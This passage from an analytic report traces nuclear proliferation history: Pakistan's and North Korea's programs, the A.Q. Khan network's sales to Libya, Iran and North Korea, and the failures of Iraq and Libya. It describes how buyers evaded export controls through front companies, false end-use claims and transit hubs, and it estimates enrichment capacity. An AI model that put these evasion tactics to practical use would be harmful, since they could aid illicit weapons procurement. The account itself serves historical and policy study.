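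This is the clearest case of a refusal to sell delaying a program. Pakistan had no unsafeguarded reactor to make plutonium for weapons until 1998, twenty years later. The same French company had also agreed to sell a reprocessing plant to South Korea, which gave it up in 1976 under American pressure and never built a bomb. South Korea relied on American troops for its defence and could not risk losing them. Pakistan had less to lose, and it already had a second route to a bomb.

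That route was uranium enrichment. In September 1974 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, offered Bhutto his services. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with copied centrifuge designs, and in July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own laboratory. The laboratory built its plant at Kahuta and first enriched uranium in April 1978, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005).

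### Buying around the list

Pakistan's industry could not make most of the centrifuge parts, so the government bought them in Europe. Purchases began in August 1975. S. A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors. Purchases sped up after Khan returned with contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

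Inverters, vacuum valves and strong steel tubes were dual-use goods that the trigger list left out, so many sellers needed no licence to export them. Pakistan also placed orders through trading companies, so manufacturers often did not know the real customer. In 1978 a small British firm called Weargate bought inverters from the British subsidiary of Emerson Electric, supposedly for a textile mill. A member of Parliament, Frank Allaun, asked the government about the sale, and later that year Britain put such inverters under export control, but the first consignment had already left.

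Pakistan then tried to buy the components and assemble the inverters itself. Canadian officials seized a shipment of these components in Montreal in 1980, but earlier shipments had already gone through. The British and Canadian measures slowed and complicated Pakistan's purchasing, but each came after Pakistan had begun to receive the goods it covered. A government that controls exports by list has to know what the buyer needs, and in the 1970s governments usually learned this from the buyer's orders.

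The purchasing network needed a state's backing. Its agents had diplomatic posts, and Khan's government would not hand him over. A Dutch court convicted him of nuclear espionage in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons. Prosecutors gave up, partly because they could not serve him with one in Pakistan. American intelligence officers who wanted to keep watching Khan had twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him.

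Pakistan caused some of the delay itself. According to Montgomery in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the centrifuge took six years to develop, compared with Kemp's average of two. Pakistani scientists had been planning a simpler machine with a single short rotor, but they dropped it for Khan's design, which joined several rotor sections together. Urenco had already abandoned that design. The copied plans were incomplete and contained errors. They also left out what the original engineers knew from experience, such as why they had chosen one material over another. Khan's laboratory also competed with the country's atomic energy commission, and hardly anyone supervised him.

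It is therefore hard to say how long export controls delayed Pakistan on the uranium route. Without its European suppliers, Pakistan might have failed, or might have built the simpler machine sooner.

### Chinese help and the Afghan war

China gave Pakistan help that the European companies could not. In the early 1980s Khan obtained the blueprints of the bomb that China had tested in 1966. By his later account, China also gave Pakistan about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1982, enough for two weapons. China has never confirmed this, but if it is true, Pakistan had the material for a bomb before Kahuta could produce it. Supplier controls did not restrict China, because it belonged to neither the NPT nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group at the time.

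The United States learned of Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and cut off economic and military aid in April 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main base for arming the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the United States agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years. From 1985 American law required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so until 1990, when Bush declined and most aid stopped, a year after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

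Pakistan had made enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s, but the United States kept certifying for years afterward that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. American officials knew about the program from an early stage, but they needed Pakistan's help with the war in Afghanistan. India tested five devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May.

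### North Korea: a reactor from published plans

North Korea received a small research reactor and training from the Soviet Union in the 1960s, but it built its own reactor to make plutonium for weapons. Work began at Yongbyon around 1980, and the reactor was running by 1986. North Korea based it on Calder Hall, a British station opened in 1956 to produce both plutonium and electricity, whose design Britain had described in published papers. This type of reactor runs on natural uranium, uses graphite to slow the neutrons and is cooled by carbon dioxide. North Korea had its own uranium and graphite, so it did not need to import heavy water or enriched fuel, the two inputs that a supplier could most easily have refused.

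North Korea's reactor generates about 5 megawatts of electricity and about 25 of heat, and can produce roughly one significant quantity of plutonium a year. North Korea also built a reprocessing plant resembling one in Belgium that a group of European countries had openly described.

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which had promised it power reactors. The treaty gave it eighteen months to accept safeguards, but it took more than six years. When inspectors arrived in 1992, their samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The IAEA asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

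In 1994 the American government considered bombing Yongbyon but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would shell Seoul, so it negotiated a deal instead. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under inspection in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and a promise of two power reactors of a type less suited to weapons. The freeze lasted eight years and also stopped work on two much larger reactors, which North Korea never finished.

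That freeze is the largest delay outsiders imposed on North Korea, and it came from a bargain rather than a refusal to sell. It ended in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, claiming that only one day of the old notice period remained. It then reprocessed about 8,000 used fuel rods and tested a plutonium device on 9 October 2006. The yield was less than a kiloton, far below the Nagasaki bomb's, so the test was probably a partial failure, but it left little doubt that the country could make a weapon.

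### North Korean enrichment since 2002

North Korea got Pakistani centrifuges through Khan. Montgomery notes that they did not speed up its first bomb, because the 2006 device used plutonium. But North Korea made better use of the technology than Khan's other customers. It started from the more advanced of the two Pakistani models and was probably making the parts itself by 2009.

In April 2003 German authorities did stop one shipment to North Korea, of aluminium tubing whose dimensions suited the outer casings of those centrifuges. But satellite images in Lewis and Lair's *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?* (2025) show that the enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, was already under construction in 2002. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009.

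On 3 June 2026 state media showed the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, walking between rows of centrifuges in a new plant. They did not give its location, but it is probably at Yongbyon, where satellite images had shown a building under construction since December 2024, according to Davenport (2026), in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. The IAEA confirmed in a report dated 28 August that this building was the plant shown. It found room for 28 cascades, or groups of connected centrifuges, and signs that an annex at Kangson had been running since January, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). In mid-September work began on another annex, at the older Yongbyon enrichment building, as Zwirko (2026) reported in *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon*.

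VERTIC, a London organisation that studies treaty verification, estimates that the new plant holds about 9,184 centrifuges, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports that VERTIC puts the country's total capacity at 90,900 SWU a year, enough for about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade HEU. That is more than 13 significant quantities a year.

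The old reactor now adds little. Its latest reprocessing campaign probably yielded four to six kilograms of plutonium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025). The HEU figure is less certain because it assumes that all the centrifuges run, and nobody outside North Korea has measured how well they work. Still, the country's capacity to make weapons-grade material has clearly grown. 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) estimates that it doubled between 2021 and 2025, while foreign governments watched by satellite.

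The table's first-weapon dates for Israel and Pakistan are estimates, as neither country has published its date. North Korea's is the date of its first test.

| | Israel | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What suppliers denied | An American plutonium-producing reactor without strict safeguards (1956) | The French reprocessing plant (1978); Canadian reactor fuel; some British and Canadian electronics | Aluminium tubing for centrifuges (2003) |
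| What replaced it | A French reactor and reprocessing plant; Norwegian heavy water | Enrichment at Kahuta with parts from European firms; a Chinese bomb design | Centrifuge parts made at home; the plutonium route had needed few imports |
| Years from decision to first weapon | About 12 (1955 to 1967) | About 12 to 15 (1972 to the mid or late 1980s) | Decision date unknown; about 26 from the start of reactor construction to the 2006 test |
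| Time that controls cost | About one year | About 20 years on the plutonium route; unclear on the uranium route | Little from refusals to sell; eight years from the negotiated freeze |
| What only a government could have supplied | A military alliance with France, peaceful-use pledges that Norway would accept, and control over what inspectors saw | Embassies that bought parts, refuge for Khan, Chinese help, and a role in the Afghan war that Washington needed | Territory closed to inspectors, an army that deterred an attack, and treaty membership to bargain with |

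## The A.Q. Khan network and its government customers

A.Q. Khan's purchasing network, which had evaded the supplier controls to bring European centrifuge parts to Pakistan, began selling to other countries in the mid-1980s. It offered enrichment machines, a workshop to make more of them, and the drawings of a bomb. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2010) summary of a talk by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, traditionally only states could offer such help, but Khan's business showed that private sellers could too. A rich terrorist group might therefore have bought what it could not build, but the customers Khan admitted to were Iran, Libya and North Korea.

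### From stolen drawings to an export business

In May 1972 Khan joined a Dutch laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, to help strengthen the metal parts of centrifuges. Within a week he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo. He had no clearance to enter it, but his employers let him go there repeatedly. In late 1974 they asked him to translate the newest German centrifuge designs into Dutch, which gave him 16 days alone with the documents.

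*The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reports that Khan had a limited security clearance partly because Dutch officials believed his wife, a South African with a British passport, was Dutch. His colleague Frits Veerman, a photographer, later said that he had warned his superiors in 1975 and that Khan had asked him for pictures of the centrifuges. In October 1975 the Dutch authorities had Khan moved away from enrichment work, and two months later he left for Pakistan. Breivik and Toft found no evidence that Pakistan had planted him. His thesis supervisor had recommended him for the job, and he seems to have seized the opportunity once he was inside.

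By the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory in Pakistan was moving from its first centrifuge, the P-1, to the P-2, which had a steel rotor and spun about twice as fast. That left him with surplus P-1 parts. He also began to order twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services missed the change, according to Laufer, because they believed he was working only for Pakistan.

Khan ran the business through friends. His chief organiser was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met him while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. Others were engineers and traders in Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa, some of whom had supplied Pakistan since the 1970s. Workshops in several countries made different parts, and probably only a few people in each workshop knew what the parts were for. Most of the main figures gathered only once, at Tahir's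 wedding in Dubai, which Khan paid for.

### A centrifuge plant for Libya

Khan first offered centrifuges to Libya in January 1984. Libya declined because it lacked the people and the industry, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). It received some drawings and components in 1991 after a second round of talks, but UN sanctions the next year left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai. Libya returned to Khan in 1995 and in 1997 received 20 assembled P-1 machines and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two sample P-2s. It then ordered 5,000 of them, and later 10,000.

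Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, estimate that 10,000 P-2s could do about 50,000 SWU of enrichment a year. That is enough for about nine significant quantities of HEU. The network promised a complete plant with piping, power supplies, training and a workshop where Libyans could make spare parts. Normally only governments, or large companies with full government support, sell such plants.

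The price usually reported for Libya's deal with the Khan network is 100 million dollars, a Bush administration figure. *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006) cites lower figures from Libyan officials, who put it at more than 50 million, and from a son of Muammar Gaddafi, who said at least 40 million. Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments, but the agency's report contains no total. The lower figures may be what Libya had paid before the deal collapsed, since most of the order never arrived.

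Each P-2 has about 100 parts, so the order required roughly a million, which the network decided to make outside Pakistan. Tahir took a contract for some of the aluminium parts to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian firm with about 30 permanent staff, and said the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. According to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), Tahir also placed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, in the factory as a consultant. Tinner collected each drawing once the part was finished, and staff said he erased the drawings from the factory's computer. The aluminium came from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, and no export control covered it.

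Laufer and others value this contract at 13 million dollars. The Malaysian police put it at 13 million ringgit, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005) gives 3.4 million dollars, which is what 13 million ringgit were worth. The larger dollar figure probably comes from confusing the two currencies.

SCOPE sent the parts to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. Dubai's free trade zone had few meaningful controls, so the network could repackage goods there and send them on to Libya. The police found no document in SCOPE's files that mentioned Libya as the destination.

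According to Montgomery, American and British intelligence had known since 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and they followed these centrifuge parts from the factory. On 4 October 2003 the authorities searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, in the Italian port of Taranto and seized five containers. The police list of their contents adds up to about 25,400 parts, roughly 2.5 percent of the million Libya needed. The Arms Control Association has noted that the searchers missed another container of P-2 parts on the ship. That container reached Libya in March 2004, and Libya reported it.

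Malaysian police showed photographs of the seized parts to the country's nuclear experts, who could not confirm that they were for a centrifuge. The police had a reason to report this, since the prime minister's son held a stake in SCOPE's parent company. But the parts resembled ordinary industrial ones, and a customs officer who did not know the buyer would have had little reason to stop them.

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its weapons program. It handed over bomb documents that the network had supplied about two years earlier. They appear to describe a Chinese warhead tested in 1966, and some of the drawings were missing. Libya said it had never worked on the design, and the IAEA found no sign that it had. The network had not delivered any rotating parts for the P-2 centrifuges Libya had ordered, so Libya could not assemble any from the shipments. Libya still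 had not enriched any uranium nearly twenty years after Khan's first offer.

### What Iran and North Korea received

Iran received P-1 drawings in 1987, after Khan's associates offered it a package that also included materials for 2,000 centrifuges. Between 1994 and 1996 it received a duplicate set of drawings and components for 500 centrifuges, and in about 1995 it received P-2 drawings. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Iran paid about 3 million dollars for two containers of used centrifuges, in cash delivered in two briefcases. Some of the machines were defective and contaminated with traces of uranium, and Iran resented paying full price. It also received a 15-page document on casting uranium metal into weapon parts, which it says it did not use, and it denies ever receiving a weapon design.

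Much less is known about Khan's dealings with North Korea. Khan confessed to supplying the country, and in 2005 Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, confirmed that Khan had provided centrifuge machines and designs. Pakistan was buying North Korean missiles at the time of the transfers, and Khan made at least 13 trips to North Korea. Many analysts suspect that Pakistan traded centrifuges for the missiles, but Musharraf insisted that it paid with money.

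### Why the known customers were governments

Price alone does not explain why the known customers were all governments. Few private groups could have paid for Libya's order, but Aum Shinrikyo could easily have afforded the $3 million that Iran reportedly paid.

The goods themselves were a bigger obstacle, because the network sold machines, drawings and a little uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, but as far as anyone knows never fissile material. Iran, for example, bought components for 500 centrifuges. At 1 SWU a year each, those machines would have to run continuously for almost eleven years to produce one significant quantity of HEU, roughly enough for a bomb.

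Buyers also needed a great deal that the network did not provide. Libya failed even though it had bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger, sent technicians to Spain for training, and had other sites to use when it decided in 2002 to move its centrifuges for security reasons. A group in hiding that bought the same machines would have had almost none of this support.

The sellers had their own reasons to avoid terrorists. Khan relied on Pakistan's protection, and he would probably have lost it if a group had used his goods. Some of his suppliers also had justifications that made sense only if the buyers were states. *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich 2006) quotes the journalist Steve Coll's interviews with two of them. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa who worked on a small plant for Libya, said that at one bomb a year Libya would need two centuries to catch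 up with Israel. Peter Griffin, a British trader who supplied Pakistan but denies any part in the later sales, thought the world would be safer if everyone had "a big stick".

Buyers and sellers also had to worry about traps. In October 1990 an intermediary offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment in Khan's name. Iraqi officials suspected a sting but asked for a sample, which they later said they never received. The Gulf War began three months after the offer. A seller approached by an unknown group would have had at least as much reason to be suspicious.

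However, investigators know about these sales mostly because governments admitted to them or inspectors found the equipment. Even Libya, the most open of the three, at first hid about a decade of contact with Khan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. It corrected its account only after members of the network told the IAEA more. A group that bought only documents might never have been noticed, because it would not have needed a building to house centrifuges. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form.

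Osama bin Laden sent emissaries to contact the network in 1998 to try to buy from it, according to fragmentary intelligence cited by former CIA director George Tenet (Rediff, 2009). Dawn's *no sign of nuke tech transfer to al qaeda* reports that Jehangir Karamat, Pakistan's ambassador in Washington, said there was no evidence of a sale. Karamat was not a neutral witness, because he had been army chief and Khan had accused him of knowing about the North Korean deals. But no evidence of a sale has become public. Al-Qaeda's leaders did meet Pakistani nuclear scientists who were not part of Khan's business.

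### A possible fourth customer

Khan or his associates also approached Syria and Egypt, and Pakistani investigators reportedly concluded that nothing came of the approaches. In 2004 John Bolton, then a senior American arms control official, said the network had more customers than he could discuss publicly.

The main reason to suspect a fourth customer is that some goods are missing. Libya warned that some of its order had never arrived. Tahir said that the network had stopped a consignment of complete P-2s in Dubai and destroyed it. Breivik and Toft find this hard to believe because the machines were so valuable. The missing goods could have gone to an unknown buyer or to Iran, or they could still be in a warehouse.

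Syria is one of the countries most often named as another possible customer. Testimony to the US Congress in 2006 included a claim that the CIA had revealed a sale to Syria. But Syria's known secret project was the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, and Khan's network dealt in centrifuges. None of this evidence is strong enough to identify another customer.

### How far the Pakistani state was involved

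In a televised confession on 4 February 2004, Khan said that no government official had authorised his sales. Musharraf pardoned him within about a day but kept him under house arrest. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly.

Few experts believe Khan acted alone. The army guarded his laboratory, which had access to cargo planes and could send goods abroad without customs inspection. Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* quotes an aide to Musharraf who said Khan had "a complete blank check". In 1999 the government published an advertisement that listed gas centrifuges among goods for export. Two former American officials said General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, had told them Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran. Beg called one of these accounts a lie but later admitted that Khan had told him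 about a transfer of used centrifuges.

The Pakistani government's role probably varied by customer. Albright and Hinderstein think it is most likely to have known about or approved the sales to North Korea. Libya's large order looks more like private business, since workshops elsewhere made the parts and Khan had lost control of his laboratory in March 2001. Even so, Libya's first machines came from Pakistan, and private traders could sell centrifuge plants only because they had designs and expertise from a state program.

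### Did the network slow its customers down?

Most writers think Khan sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. Albright and Hinderstein argue that without him Iran and Libya would have been "severely hindered", and that his drawings let Iran skip many difficult research steps.

Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argues that the network slowed its customers, and he counts the spread of Khan's centrifuges as a success for nonproliferation. The customers had the same incomplete plans and lack of practical knowledge that had already delayed Pakistan. Khan himself said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. Because every customer used the same parts, intelligence services learned what to look for, and exposing the network also exposed the programs it supplied.

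The timing offers some support for this. Kemp puts the average time to develop a centrifuge at two years, but Iran received its drawings in 1987 and first fed gas into a machine in 1999. Libya signed its first deal in 1991 and did not successfully test a single centrifuge until 2000.

These delays would count against Khan only if his customers could have done better without him. Libya probably could not have, since it had worked on centrifuges with a foreign expert from the early 1980s until 1992 and never produced one that ran. Montgomery's point about exposure is stronger for Libya, because intelligence services followed its parts from the factory and it gave up its program soon after the seizure.

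An opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, fifteen years after the first drawings arrived. When inspectors visited, they recognised Khan's design, as Gordon Corera recounted in a talk published as the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006). Knowledge of the machines later helped the makers of Stuxnet, a computer virus that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. But Iran kept building, and most of the 19,000 centrifuges it had in 2014 were copies of the P-1. A state with the time and space to install thousands of machines can produce a lot of enriched uranium even with a poor design.

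North Korea is the hardest case for Montgomery's argument, because it made far better use of Khan's technology than Iran or Libya did. Its purchasing network was also better than Iran's, using outside brokers and many transit countries, according to *Success and failure in nuclear proliferation network strategies*. Montgomery notes that North Korea's first bomb used plutonium. But the American accusation in 2002 that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium helped end the freeze on its plutonium program, so Khan's sales may have hastened that bomb without supplying any of its material.

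Montgomery's argument is strongest for buyers with few engineers and little protection from foreign pressure. A non-state group would have fewer engineers and less protection than Libya had.

### Prosecutions and Resolution 1540

By Breivik and Toft's count, eight countries had charged about fifteen people with breaking export control laws by February 2007. Only three had been convicted and sentenced to prison, and all three had supplied Pakistan rather than its customers. The longest sentence, just over seven years, went to Rainer Vollmerich, a German who had shipped goods to Pakistan through South Africa. A Dutch court gave Henk Slebos, a friend of Khan's from university, four months, and he appealed. Other cases were still open, including those of Urs Tinner, his father and his brother in Switzerland.

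Secrecy made the trials harder. Swiss prosecutors asked the United States for information and got none, and four countries left German requests for help unanswered. Breivik and Toft think governments were probably protecting intelligence sources. Malaysia arrested Tahir in 2004 under a law that allowed detention without trial. According to Dawn, an official said Tahir would not go to court because his offences had taken place "at an international level". The Taipei Times (2008) reported that the investigation cleared SCOPE, which later closed. Pakistan questioned as many as 25 employees of Khan's laboratory and prosecuted none. In September 2004 it passed a law that punished illegal nuclear exports with up to 14 years in prison, but did not apply it to past sales. Khan died in 2021.

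The UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It outlaws help to non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires every state to maintain effective export controls. The United States had proposed it in September 2003, shortly before the BBC China seizure. The resolution binds all UN members, including countries such as Malaysia that had never joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines are voluntary.

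Albright and Hinderstein expected many governments to need extensive help writing and enforcing such laws. Membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had not been enough either. Turkey and South Africa belonged to it, and companies in both countries made parts for the network. That membership let those companies buy goods from other member countries with almost no checks on how they would use them.

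## What government backing provides, and why Iraq and Libya still failed

Libya had the money for a centrifuge plant but never enriched any uranium. Iraq spent far more and employed thousands of people, and it also failed to build a bomb. Iran learned to enrich uranium almost to weapons grade but has not built a bomb. Governments backed all three programs but gave them very different amounts of help.

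### What a government adds to money

A government controls land where it can build large plants and keep strangers out. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain and stored much of its most enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. A government can also keep a program going for decades. Iran received its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 and began enriching to 60 percent in 2021, four presidents later.

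Governments can import openly. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, so it could order a research reactor from France, laboratories for handling radioactive material from Italy, and natural uranium from Portugal and Niger, all for a civilian program. Governments can also train people at public expense and give them careers. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who later led Iraq's secret program, earned his doctorate in Britain, worked at the European physics laboratory CERN, and returned to a job at a national research centre. Libya, by contrast, had only about three million people in 1980 and few engineers. The shortage got worse in 1983, when the United States barred Libyan students from nuclear courses.

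A government can keep secrets more easily because it can imprison people who reveal them. After Mordechai Vanunu described Dimona to the Sunday Times in 1986, Israeli agents kidnapped him in Rome, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years. A terrorist group can threaten its members, but a member who goes to the police gains the state's protection.

Many governments cannot deter an attack on their nuclear sites. The United States decided against bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 because it feared retaliation against Seoul. Iraq, Syria and Iran posed no comparable threat, and Israel bombed nuclear sites in all three.

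### The raid on Osirak

Osirak was a 40-megawatt French reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

Experts still disagree about how dangerous the Osirak reactor was. Its fuel was about 93 percent U-235 and contained very little of the U-238 that turns into plutonium. To make much plutonium, Iraq would have had to irradiate extra uranium in a building where French technicians worked and IAEA inspectors visited. The rule of one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day gives about 12 kilograms for a year of 300 working days, but that rule applies to reactors that run on natural uranium.

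In *Revisiting Osirak*, the political scientist Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used newly available Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had no organised weapons program before the raid. Some officials and scientists wanted the option of a bomb, but the work had drifted without a firm decision. Saddam Hussein made that decision after the raid. He released Jafar, whom the regime had jailed after he spoke up for an arrested colleague, and put him in charge of a secret effort to enrich uranium.

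In Braut-Hegghammer's account, the raid therefore forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also gave the weapons program the political support it had lacked. How much the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor, which nobody can know.

### Iraq's secret enrichment program

Jafar's team relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms so that the lighter and heavier ones land in different places. American engineers had used the method at Oak Ridge during the war but gave it up because it needed so much electricity and labour. Much of their work was public, export controls covered little of the equipment, and Western intelligence agencies weren't looking for a method that everyone else had abandoned.

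Iraq's program grew quickly, from 400 people and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 people and $10 billion afterwards, according to *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osirak* (Reiter, 2005). These figures are rough, and other cost estimates are lower, but even half of $10 billion would be 250 times the $20 million that Kemp thought might pay for a small centrifuge plant.

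IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha about twice a year throughout the 1980s. They checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in undeclared buildings on the same site.

In 1987 a second team, led by the engineer Mahdi Obeidi, began work on centrifuges under Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law. The German company H+H Metalform sold Iraq machines for shaping metal cylinders and introduced the Iraqis to German engineers who had worked on European centrifuges. Some of these engineers brought designs to Baghdad, and one, Karl-Heinz Schaab, also sold Iraq carbon-fibre rotors. Iraqi buyers took over a British machine-tool maker, Matrix Churchill, which exported lathes to Iraq under British government licences. By 1990 Obeidi's team had a centrifuge that worked on a test stand.

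Most of these sellers could say that they were supplying an industrialising country that had oil money. They also knew that European governments, which saw Iraq as a counterweight to Iran, were in no hurry to stop the trade. Sellers would have had neither advantage if a private group had ordered the same machines.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and Kamel then ordered a crash program to make one bomb by April 1991. Iraq would take the HEU from the French and Soviet reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting, rather than from either enrichment project, and use it before inspectors noticed it was gone. The fuel held roughly enough for one weapon. Coalition aircraft began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991 and stopped the work at an early stage.

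The crash program shows how little protection inspections give once a government has decided to break the rules, because Iraq only needed to finish between two visits. The plan also depended on HEU that the state held on its own territory for a lawful purpose, and no terrorist group has such a supply.

### How close Iraq came

After the war, inspectors found a much larger program than Western governments had expected. David Kay, who led several of the early inspections, thought Iraq had been 12 to 18 months from a bomb. Weapons experts the IAEA consulted in 1992 reportedly estimated three years or more.

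In its fuller 1997 account, the IAEA judged that Iraq had been at or near success in several areas, including electromagnetic enrichment and early centrifuge work. But it found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapons-grade material in its own plants. Iraq's electromagnetic separators produced about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium in total, nearly all of it far below weapons grade.

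Much of the gap between the estimates comes from their different assumptions. Kay's short estimate makes sense if the separators at Tarmiya, Iraq's main plant, would soon have run as designed. But by January 1991 only a handful were running, and even the Americans had constant breakdowns with machines of this kind.

### Bombing, management or war

Braut-Hegghammer's evidence indicates that Iraq's most serious effort to build a bomb began after the 1981 raid. That makes it hard to credit the raid without qualification, as its admirers do, for Iraq's not having a bomb when it invaded Kuwait. But the raid did deny Iraq a reactor, and electromagnetic separation turned out to be a very slow substitute.

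In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans attributes such failures to bad management. He argues that a bomb program depends on scientists who care about their professional standards and can tell their superiors the truth. Leaders usually leave such people alone in states with strong institutions, but where power is personal, they threaten and bribe them, change the plan on impulse, and reward whoever promises the most. The scientists learn to please the leader rather than solve the problem. On this view, Saddam's program was already failing for internal reasons when the war ended it, and it was unlikely to have succeeded soon.

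Braut-Hegghammer agrees in *Unclear Physics* (2016) that the regime managed the program badly, but describes a different fault. Saddam had weakened the institutions that could have checked on the scientists, so in the early 1980s nobody above them could judge their progress. They pursued several methods at once and faced few consequences when they missed their targets. The work sped up after Kamel took control in the late 1980s.

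Hymans's account implies that Iraq would probably have gone on missing its targets without the 1991 war, whereas Braut-Hegghammer's implies that the war interrupted a program that had started to improve. Nearly a decade of work on electromagnetic enrichment produced almost no enriched uranium, which fits Hymans's account better. Braut-Hegghammer's account fits the centrifuge work, where Obeidi had a working machine in three years, although German engineers helped and an enrichment plant needs many such machines.

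The Gulf War is the least disputed cause of Iraq's failure. The coalition bombed Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, and inspectors empowered by the UN Security Council destroyed or removed what remained, including the main sites that coalition planners had not known about. But Saddam provoked the war himself by invading Kuwait.

### Libya's unfinished cascades

Libya's failure is easier to explain, because Libya made so little use of what it bought from Khan. Late in 2000, Libyan technicians began installing centrifuges at Al Hashan in three groups of 9, 19 and 64 machines. They completed only the group of nine, and never fed uranium into it. In April 2002 they took everything apart and moved it to another site. Even if all 92 machines had worked, each producing 1 SWU a year, they would have needed almost 60 years to enrich one significant quantity of uranium.

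Braut-Hegghammer traces Libya's failure to how Muammar Gaddafi governed. Gaddafi distrusted formal institutions and replaced much of the state with committees, and the nuclear program had to work inside what was left. It had a Soviet research reactor and a laboratory at Tajura, near Tripoli, but too few trained people and no organisation that could plan a large technical project, follow it for years and notice when it was going wrong. The UN sanctions of the 1990s made it harder to buy equipment, but Libya had achieved little before them.

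Montgomery adds that Gaddafi may have wanted the program as much for bargaining as for a weapon. Gaddafi eventually traded it for better relations with Washington and London. Montgomery calls an organisation's ability to use imported technology its absorption capacity, and argues that those who seek help are often the least able to use it.

A non-state group with the same machines would have had even fewer resources. It might still have avoided one of Libya's problems, because a few committed people could be easier to supervise than a neglected government department.

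### Iran: the capability without the bomb

Iran makes its own centrifuges and has run thousands of them for years, which Iraq and Libya could not do. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted an organised weapons program in 2003. The IAEA reached a similar conclusion in 2015, but said that some weapons-related work had continued until 2009.

Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and limited enrichment to 3.67 percent. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By June 2025 it had accumulated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. By the formula for separative work, enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 97 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Producing the stock took around 55,000 separative work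 units, almost three years of output from the 19,000 centrifuges Iran had in 2014.

IAEA head Rafael Grossi said this was enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to weaponise, but did not mean that Iran had a bomb, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify*. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has ever enriched uranium to 60 percent.

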